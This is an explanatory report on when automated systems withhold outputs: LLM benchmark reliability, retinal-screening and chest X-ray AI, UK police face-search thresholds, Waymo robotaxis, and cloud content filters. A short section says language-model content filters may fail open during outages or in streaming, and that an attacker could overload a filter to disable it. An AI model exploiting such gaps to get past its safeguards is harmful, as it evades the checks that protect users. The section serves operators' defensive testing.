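Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The leading models do better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every attempt, and half from questions it got right on only some attempts.

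These scores don't fairly estimate how models handle everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier group had failed it. They also counted refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its score on the stricter measure by 4.4 percentage points. In a fail-closed system, a refusal would go to the fallback, while a wrong answer might reach the user, so an operator should count them separately.

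The comparison with people is also incomplete. Volunteers working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the leading models' single-try scores. They answered each question only once and did not see the other three versions. If errors were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time. Nobody has measured the real figure, so the test does not show that people are more reliable than the models, even though the questions are easy for people. Setting a floor based on human performance requires human results on the same measure.

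The overall scores also combine different skills. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on all 16 attempts for 97.5% of the mathematical and algorithmic families, but for only 69.9% of the visual ones. The visual score is the relevant one for a system that reads charts.

### Private, specialised and repeated tests

Keeping the questions private is the most direct protection against contamination. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions, which outsiders can inspect for errors, and kept 432 private. Questions may not stay private, though, because a tester who runs a model on its developer's servers has to send them there.

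Specialised tests are more relevant to a particular use than general ones. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale developed with a US government AI institute to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. A pharmaceutical company would need a different test to check whether a model is accurate enough for its chemists.

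Few industries have a ready-made test of this kind. The insurer could build one from recent letters that two clerks have sorted independently, and ask an outside auditor to hold the answers. The test would be expensive to maintain, but it would match the system's purpose more closely than any public benchmark.

Repeated trials show whether an average comes from steady or erratic performance. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables of data and a set about logical fallacies, but answered each table question more consistently across trials. An operator could not have seen that difference in a single run. But asking 500 questions five times does not produce 2,500 independent results, so repetition cannot make up for having too few questions.

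### Retesting after each change

A benchmark result applies to one version of a system with one set of settings. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much GPT-6.2 Astra reasoned before answering, its single-try score fell only from 97.8% to 94.9%, but its score on the stricter measure fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. The same change made almost no difference to Gemini 4 Neon. An operator who reduces reasoning to save money cannot predict which result they will get.

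The model can also change even if the operator does nothing. During the study, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company still requesting the old model would have received answers from the new one, so its earlier test results would no longer have applied.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's duties into specific checks for every stage of a system's life, including one for changes in the incoming data. Driouich and colleagues consider it a gap when a provider tests a system carefully before release but doesn't monitor it once it is live.

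Paul and Nandy sort changes by how much checking they require. Some require an automatic robustness test within four hours, others also require a staff review within 48 hours, and a newly discovered capability requires a full reassessment. The full set of pre-release checks for the chatbot took about 45 minutes, so the time required is a poor reason to skip them.

They doubt that rebuilding a document library clearly counts as a "substantial modification" under the Act. But a provider can hardly know whether a rebuild affects compliance without retesting, so the safest policy is to keep the new version out of use until it passes.

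Frequent retesting can make a system appear more accurate than it is. If a developer produces ten versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests each on a fresh set of 500 questions, the chance that at least one scores 460 or more is slightly better than even. If the developer reuses the same questions, it may gradually adapt the system to them. Bean and colleagues recommend holding some questions back. A developer could use one set for everyday work and keep another for the release decision, with a limit on the number of attempts.

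### Official guidance on benchmarks

NIST published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It describes its contents as voluntary and preliminary, and acknowledges that automated benchmark evaluations cannot meet every objective.

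An international network of government AI institutes built on that draft. Its ten members include the EU, the UK, the US and Japan. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance document that July, after a meeting in Seoul.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they pick a test. It also advises them to inspect questions by hand where possible, document how the test relates to their purpose, and consider whether it is saturated or contaminated. If they compare a system with people, the human results should be statistically sound too. If software grades the answers, they should check a representative sample of its grades against human judgements.

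A provider could use most of this as a checklist before basing a floor on a public benchmark. However, the guidance covers only existing automated tests, mainly of what models can do, and leaves out tests of safeguards and AI agents. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a provider that follows every step still has to decide which score is high enough.

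## Medical devices that withhold a result

Before a medical device is tested in a trial, its developer and the regulator can agree on a passing score. The trial measures how accurate the device is and how often it gives no result. IDx-DR, which screens people with diabetes for eye disease, passed such a trial in 2017 and gave a result for 96% of patients. At a German hospital that used it without widening patients' pupils, it gave a result for 67%. In both the trial and the hospital, it detected about nine in ten of the patients with disease whom it assessed, so the detection rate alone would not have shown that it gave fewer results at the hospital.

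### Checking the photograph before the diagnosis

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, and treatment works best when it starts early. IDx-DR lets an ordinary clinic screen for the disease without an eye specialist.

An operator takes two photographs of each eye. An algorithm checks their focus, colour and exposure, and whether they show the right part of the retina. If the photographs are inadequate, the operator retakes them. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times. If those attempts also fail, the output is "insufficient quality" and the patient gets no diagnosis. Only adequate photographs reach a second algorithm, which reports whether the disease is more than mild, which is when the patient should see a specialist.

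This output gate depends on the quality of the photograph, not on confidence in the diagnosis, so a sharp photograph of an unusual retina will pass even if the diagnosis that follows is wrong.

When the device withholds a result, the clinic has to provide the fallback. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a warning that patients without a result should always be retested or referred immediately, according to the agency's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. A missing result is a reason for concern because a patient whose photographs are inadequate even with widened pupils may have a cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy.

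### The trial of IDx-DR

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary care practices. The operators, who had never photographed an eye, received four hours of training.

To provide an independent reference, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes with a different camera and scanned the retina for swelling. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing IDx-DR's results. The system's maker, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and denied the company access to it until the data were final.

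The trial required sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the system detects, to exceed 85%. Specificity, the share of other patients it correctly clears, had to exceed 82.5%. Among the 819 patients with both a result and a reference grade, IDx-DR detected 173 of 198 diseased patients (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). The main published figures, 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model also corrects for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients.

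The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% floor. The interval for specificity starts at 88.3%, well above its floor. The formal statistical test used thresholds lower than these floors, 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity, and the trial clearly ruled out values below those thresholds.

Human performance gives some support for the choice of 85%. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who directly examined the eye detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, as judged by the same grading standard. But those studies involved different patients, so the figures do not show how a specialist would have done in this trial.

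IDx also set a minimum for coverage in its test plan, which required newly trained operators to get four usable photographs from at least 80% of patients. In the trial, IDx-DR gave a result for 819 (96.1%) of the 852 patients with a reference grade. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the images.

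### Counting patients who got no result

The published sensitivity leaves out the 33 patients for whom IDx-DR gave no result. Ten of them had more than mild disease. The table shows three ways to count them.

| Treatment of the 33 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173 / 198 = 87.4% | 556 / 621 = 89.5% |
| Counted as failures | 173 / 208 = 83.2% | 556 / 644 = 86.3% |
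| Counted as referred to a specialist | 183 / 208 = 88.0% | 556 / 644 = 86.3% |

If they count as failures, sensitivity falls below the 85% floor. The trial would still have passed its formal test, because the lower confidence bound is about 77%, above the 75% limit. If all 33 see a specialist, sensitivity rises slightly, but 23 of the referrals are unnecessary. The row that best describes a real clinic depends on how many of these patients get an appointment.

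Another 40 patients had no reference grade. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a separate worst case by assuming that IDx-DR was wrong about all 40, which lowered sensitivity to 80.7%.

Missing results are rarely spread evenly among patients. Of the 73 people without a result or a reference grade, 48% had a clouded lens or one that the readers could not grade, compared with 10% of the other 819. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the 819, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance, although the paper reports no significant difference by race. A device can be similarly accurate across groups and still withhold results from one group more often.

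### Google's system in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) was the first detailed account of such a gate in everyday use. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used Google's system. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, made an initial assessment, and then sent the photographs to an ophthalmologist. Google's system was meant to give an answer on the spot.

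The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim or blurred. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected a photograph they thought they could read. They spent time retaking photographs, and slow internet connections added delays.

The image-quality check protected patients from a diagnosis based on a bad photograph, but patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist, even though they might have had nothing wrong with their eyes. The visit could mean a long journey and a day off work, so some nurses discouraged people from taking part.

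In a larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), regional specialists also reviewed every image. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% received a referral for eye disease, poor vision or an ungradable image. Reviewing every image is safer, but it takes up the time of scarce specialists, which the system was supposed to save.

### Rejection rates in recent use

Rejection is still common. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, studied IDx-DR at a German diabetes hospital between 2020 and 2023. Of 1,716 patients, 7.8% lacked the required photographs and IDx-DR rejected the photographs of another 25.5%, which left 1,145 with a result.

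Sensitivity was 90.2% among those 1,145 patients, slightly better than in the American trial. Among all 1,716 it was 52.7%, because 130 of the 313 diseased patients had no result. More than mild disease was present in 23% of patients without a result, compared with 16% of those with one, so leaving them out removed a disproportionate share of the people screening is meant to find.

Coverage was probably low mainly because the hospital did not use eye drops. In the American trial, 23.6% of patients needed drops to get a result, so its coverage without them would have been about three-quarters. The German study also included children and other patients outside the group for which the maker had certified the product. Its reference standard was weaker too, because a single ophthalmologist examined each patient and could look at the same photographs.

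If every German patient without a result saw a specialist, the hospital would find 295 (94%) of the 313 diseased patients. That would take 900 referrals, 571 of them for patients without a result. To detect at least 85% of diseased patients overall, the hospital would need to examine about 78% of the diseased patients without a result. Even inside one hospital, 75 of the original 1,791 participants never had the planned eye examination, for reasons including early discharge and missed appointments.

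Poschkamp and colleagues also tested RetCAD, a product that gives a severity score even for poor photographs. With the maker's threshold, its sensitivity was 70.4% among patients with photographs. With a much lower threshold, it would have missed two severe cases, as many as IDx-DR, but with 766 referrals instead of 900. A low diagnostic threshold can therefore partly replace a strict quality gate. But the team chose the new threshold using the same patients, so it may perform worse on others. RetCAD's maker also provided the analyses free of charge.

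A high rejection rate does not by itself mean that a gate is too strict, because a specialist might reject the same photographs. Three other sources help to separate the two explanations:

- *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) covers Google's system at 45 sites, with one photograph from each of 4,537 patients.
- *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) covers 686 eyes at an Indian health centre.
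- *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews earlier deployments and describes one with a large gap between software and ophthalmologist.

| Setting | No grade from the software | Ungradable according to human experts |
|---|---|---|
| German hospital | 33.3% of patients | 29.1% of patients |
| 45 Indian sites | 20.9% of patients | 13.1% of patients |
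| Deployment in the 2025 review | 36% of images | 16% of images |
| Indian health centre | 0.6% of eyes | 7.3% of eyes |

In Germany, the problem was mostly the photographs, since an ophthalmologist could not grade many of them either. At the 45 Indian sites, the software rejected noticeably more than the experts did. At the Indian health centre, the software rejected too few eyes. It rejected only 4 of the 50 that the human grader found ungradable, although 21 of the 50 had cataracts. An operator comparing the systems on coverage alone would have chosen this one.

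Low rejection rates are possible without eye drops. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) found that another product, EyeArt, could grade 99.8% of 1,996 photographs from a Spanish screening programme. The programme used the same model of camera as nearly all the German examinations, so the camera alone cannot explain the German result. The software and patients both differed, so the comparison does not show which of them was responsible.

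There is less evidence on what happens to patients afterwards. The review *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) found that more patients attended follow-up appointments after AI screening. But the studies it covers lack data on ungradable images, so the finding may not hold for patients who leave without a result.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

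ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, releases a report only for chest X-rays that it classes as normal with high confidence and leaves all others to a radiologist, according to Oxipit's *UKIO 2024 highlights*. It has EU certification to issue these reports without human review.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists' readings served as the reference standard. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. It classed 120 of the 429 normal X-rays as normal.

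The results are less impressive when only the released reports are counted. ChestLink classified 130 X-rays as normal, but ten of them were abnormal, including one with a critical finding. Its coverage was 8.5%, and its selective risk was 7.7% (10 / 130). The 99.1% figure is high partly because the gate released so few reports.

The radiologists' original reports identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. This does not show that ChestLink reads X-rays better, because the radiologists also had to report on the difficult cases, and some may have left out minor findings on purpose. As Tan's condition implies, the fair comparison is with radiologists' errors on the same 130 X-rays.

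Coverage also depends on the patients. In the Danish study, ChestLink correctly identified 11.6% of outpatient X-rays as normal, compared with 7.8% of all X-rays, according to the radiology society RSNA (2023).

In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) tested another product on 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. The software scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100. The researchers subtracted the highest score from 100 to get a "normality" score and tried two thresholds for it.

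| | Strict threshold | Maker's default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays called normal | 314 (18.8%) | 753 (45.1%) |
| Urgent findings among them | 4 | 28 |
| Other clinically relevant findings among them | 11 | 81 |

The looser threshold released 439 more X-rays, of which about one in five (94) had a finding that mattered. Neither setting missed a critical case, but there were only 19 such cases. One of the four urgent findings missed at the strict threshold was a mass near the centre of the chest, later confirmed by a CT scan. The software may have missed it because it checks for widening only in the upper part of that area. A high normality score means only that the software did not find any of the ten abnormalities it looks for. The software's maker had not designed or certified it for identifying normal X-rays.

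A much larger test of ChestLink used a weaker reference, the clinicians' original reports. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes the test, which covered 82,761 X-rays in Birmingham, England. The software reported 9,821 as normal and disagreed with the clinicians in 426 cases, 15 of them clinically significant. Any abnormality that both the clinician and the software missed counted as agreement. The Danish radiologists missed more than a quarter of abnormal X-rays in their reports, so the true number of errors in Birmingham could be considerably higher.

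Hospitals in the UK cannot yet use ChestLink this way, because the law requires a person to sign off each report. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, add that radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. A hospital that counts an old, healed rib fracture as normal will measure a different error rate from one that does not.

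They also point out that once radiologists stop seeing the released X-rays, the usual audits can no longer find mistakes. They suggest having radiologists read a random sample. The sample would have to be large, because at the Birmingham rate of 15 significant errors in 9,821 reports, an audit of 500 reports would have a 47% chance of finding none.

### From a trial to a new clinic

A prospective trial tests the device together with the people who operate it, which a benchmark of stored images cannot do. A nearly identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of photographs, about ten percentage points higher than in the trial. In the laboratory, experts graded the same photographs as the software, so disease outside the frame could not count as a miss. It could in the trial, because the reference photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's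 photographs.

Many benchmarks also leave the gate untested because they exclude poor-quality inputs beforehand. Google's earlier Thai evaluation, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 gradable images. Such a test cannot predict how many photographs the system will reject in a clinic.

But a trial measures coverage only under its own conditions. In the IDx-DR trial, the company installed the equipment and supplied the eye drops, and every operator followed the same protocol. The German hospital used mostly the same camera model but skipped the drops, and its coverage was almost 30 percentage points lower. The IDx-DR trial also didn't measure whether referred patients later saw a specialist, which determines how well the fallback works.

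A clinic can check some of this with a silent trial, in which the system processes real patients' images but nobody acts on its output. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial at several centres. Coverage, the share of patients who get a result, is the easiest figure to check because it requires no specialist diagnosis. If a system gives a result for 134 of a clinic's first 200 patients, its true coverage there is probably between 60% and 73%, far below the 96% in the IDx-DR trial.

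Checking sensitivity takes much longer. The plan for the IDx-DR trial required at least 149 diseased patients. At the German hospital, where 18% of patients had more than mild disease, specialists would have to examine about 820 people to find that many.

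## Other deployed systems: lowered thresholds, skipped checks and overloaded fallbacks

In autumn 2024, British police raised the match threshold of their national face-search system because it wrongly suggested women and Black people as matches too often. They reversed the change a month later because searches were producing fewer leads. Microsoft's content filter let text through unchecked when the filter was down. In San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars stopped as designed and made a traffic jam worse.

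### How a police face search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera or a phone, and facial recognition software looks for similar faces and scores each one. The software withholds candidates that score below a threshold. If no candidate reaches it, the officer has to identify the person some other way. UK forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software.

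The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, carried out that test and reported it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). 401 volunteers supplied photographs, which the laboratory used to search about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs. In 3,513 searches the volunteer was in the collection, so the software should have found a match. In another 3,914 the volunteer was not, so any match was false.

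| Threshold | Correct match found | False match, everyone | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the collection was almost 100 times as likely to return a false match as a search for a white woman who was not in it. This ratio is imprecise because the rate for white women is rounded to 0.1%. It is also a poor guide to choosing a threshold, because at 0.70 the ratio falls to about five even though far more Black women get a false match than at 0.80.

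The person at risk from a false match is usually someone in the database who looks like the person in the submitted picture, and who is often of the same ethnic group and sex. The laboratory estimated that if the people police searched for had the same ethnic mix as people arrested, Black people would be the subject of about 10% of searches but would make up 25% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.70.

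At the strict threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but how often it found the correct person differed by race. It did so in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. A missed match can leave a crime unsolved or a missing person unidentified.

Some of these trade-offs are much better than others. Suppose police run 1,000 searches and half the people they are looking for are in the database. On the laboratory's figures, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 would lose four correct matches and remove about 150 false ones. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 would lose about 35 more correct matches and remove only about 14 more false ones. A threshold near 0.85 looks like a reasonable compromise, but these figures come from good photographs and a small collection.

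The police database is about 100 times larger than the test collection, so each search is much more likely to hit a lookalike. If each photograph's chance of a false match stayed the same and was independent of the others, a false-match rate of 0.2% would grow to about 19%. The real increase is probably smaller, because false matches tend to cluster on certain faces.

### Why the police reversed the change

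The Home Office received draft findings in March 2024, and ministers learned of the bias that October, according to *Police*, a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs had learned of it in September, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025), which drew on National Police Chiefs' Council documents. The council ordered a higher threshold but withdrew the order the next month after forces complained.

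The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%, or from 14,000 to 3,500 a month at 25,000 searches a month. According to the documents, the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but has a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces said a once effective tactic now gave results of limited benefit.

That complaint would be a good reason to lower the threshold only if most of the lost results were correct, and the published percentages don't show whether they were. If the stricter setting still found at least 91.9% of the people who were in the database, as the software did in the laboratory at 0.90, then at most about 15% of searches can have been for somebody in the database. In that case, about 41 of every 56 searches that returned something at the old setting returned only the wrong people.

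The other possibility is that blurred security-camera pictures score much lower than the laboratory's photographs, even when the match is right. The stricter threshold would then have discarded many correct matches. The laboratory notes that the threshold may need adjusting for picture quality. Police could have distinguished the two explanations by following up a sample of the searches that lost their results.

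Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The civil liberties group Liberty (2025) called it "deeply troubling" that police kept using a system they knew was biased.

The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office has disclosed that, at the operational threshold, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. Of the five thresholds in the laboratory's table, only those at 0.80 or below come close to that rate. At the threshold in use at the time of the test, false matches were therefore probably common enough for the disparity to matter.

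Secrecy also kept the decision from the people who might have challenged it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only about a week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), in which it called this "disappointing" given its regular contact with the Home Office and police. An American agency that waives a safeguard under the OMB memorandum must at least justify the waiver in writing and report it.

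### The human checks behind the threshold

The main defence of a low threshold is that a match only starts an inquiry. According to the Home Office, a trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the match, and both must look for other evidence before anyone acts on it. The software is meant to return many possible matches, and the argument is sound as long as the operator and officer remove the false ones.

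In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some investigators did not know that a facial recognition match was intelligence rather than evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's coverage, quotes this finding. Some investigators acted on possible matches without enough supporting inquiries, and in a small number of cases, officers relied on a match so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

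Inspectors also found users submitting pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. An image-quality check, like the one in IDx-DR, could reject some of these before the search. The police instead relied on training and guidance, which they had reissued after the laboratory's findings.

The number of results people have to check seems to have stayed high. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), published by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites the inspection as reporting 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That percentage may not measure the same thing as the earlier 56%, but if it does, the gate now withholds even less than it did before the change.

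This evidence does not show how often the system leads police to the wrong person. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match. CaraComp also reports that police do not always log their searches, so the statistics can't include errors that left no record. A person who becomes a suspect through an unlogged search may never find out why.

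Even a complete count of errors has to be divided by a total that suits the question. Bot Mutiny describes a five-month trial in Western Australia, where live cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. That is about one incorrect alert per 153,000 faces, or one for every 14 arrests. The first figure helps a passer-by estimate the chance of being stopped by mistake, but an officer who has just received an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

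The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which the laboratory also tested. Wilding and Boffey reported that it should start operating in 2026, but the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) now says forces can roll it out from next year. The government also plans to create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology, and to require independent bias tests of police technologies.

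A better algorithm should let police avoid more false matches without losing as many correct ones. However, the Home Office claims that it "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", so avoiding that variation still depends on the setting. If forces find that the new system returns too few leads, they will have the same reason to lower its threshold. The planned rules would do more to prevent this if they required police to publish the system's threshold and retest before changing it.

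### Content filters that fail open

Cloud companies that rent out language models usually add a filter that checks prompts and answers for violent, sexual or otherwise harmful content. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation for its Azure OpenAI service, a request went through unfiltered if the filter was down or could not finish in time. The response carried an error message showing that the filter had not run.

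This default keeps customers' products working when the filter breaks. Customers can easily overlook it, because an unfiltered answer looks like any other unless their software reads the error message. A customer who wants the filter to fail closed can have the software withhold every answer that lacks a completed filter result, which is the same fix Jeon's release gate needed.

Streaming creates a similar choice even when the filter works. Chatbots often display an answer as the model writes it, but a filter needs a stretch of text to judge. In 2025, Azure by default held back each stretch until the filter had checked it. Customers could instead choose an asynchronous mode that displayed the text at once and checked it afterwards. Amazon Bedrock had the same two modes and the same default.

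The asynchronous mode is faster, but it releases text before the filter has finished checking it. If the filter then finds something harmful, the application can stop the answer and remove the text from the screen, though the user may already have read it. That may be acceptable for a tool that helps novelists with drafts. It makes little sense for a children's homework helper, or where the output goes straight to another program that acts on it.

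These are the settings the companies documented, and they don't show how often the filters failed or how much harmful text got through. Providers also change their defaults, so an operator can test the current behaviour by deliberately making the filter unavailable and checking whether the application still answers.

### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, though, a car also sent a remote worker a request to confirm its reading of the junction and waited for the answer.

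A few days later, Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but had sent a spike of requests. The requests formed a backlog, and some cars stood still long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service during the power cut. Afterwards it said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively, and would revise a confirmation procedure that dated from its early, more cautious deployment.

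A modest overload can produce very long waits. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. On a normal day, five requests arrive each minute and waits are short. If a power cut raises that to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait half an hour.

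Averages from normal operation would not have revealed this. Zabolotnii's check on reviewer availability would have detected the shortage, but it would not have moved the cars out of the junctions. They needed a fallback that did not depend on the remote staff.

The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could usually cope with a dark signal, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing at how many crossings a car got stuck and how long each one blocked the road. The incident does show that a cautious rule can fail for many cars at once when they all encounter the same problem.

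### When fail-closed is the wrong default

The usual argument for failing closed is that a delay can be made up for later, while a wrong arrest or a collision can't. Another is that withholding a useful output attracts much more attention than giving a wrong one. In the police example, officers noticed within a month that they were getting fewer leads, but someone the software wrongly suggests may never know it. An operator who adjusts a threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen it, even if the stricter setting was better.

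The argument against fail-closed safeguards is that withholding an output is also an action and can be dangerous. A self-driving car that stops in a junction can block an ambulance. If a screening device withholds a result, the patient may not get to a specialist.

Chow's rule helps explain why the same default can be right one day and wrong the next. Under this rule, a gate withholds an output when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from withholding. Suppose a bad crossing causes a loss of 1,000 units and a brief stop causes a loss of one. A car should then wait for confirmation whenever the chance of a bad crossing is above 0.1%. If a power cut turns the brief stop into a half-hour blockage with a loss of 50 units, the car should wait only if that chance is above 5%. The power cut may also make crossing more dangerous, but a rule that ignores the loss from waiting cannot properly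 account for either change.

A broken filter is a slightly different problem, because its failure gives no information about whether a particular answer is harmful. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, blocking everything during an outage withholds 999 harmless answers for each harmful one. For an office assistant that drafts meeting notes, failing open for ten minutes is easy to defend. The case for failing open is weaker if users can tell that the filter is down, because those who want harmful answers will then send more requests. It is weaker still if an attacker can bring the filter down by overloading it.

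Services that people depend on should not simply fail open. The police could fall back on ordinary detective work, so a stricter threshold mainly meant fewer leads, at least until somebody showed that the lost leads were good ones. Waymo's cars had no fallback while they stood in the road. Operators can often avoid choosing between failing open and failing closed by giving the system a more limited action that is safe without approval, such as pulling over to the kerb before asking for help. They also need to check that this action is still safe when every car in the city takes it at the same time.
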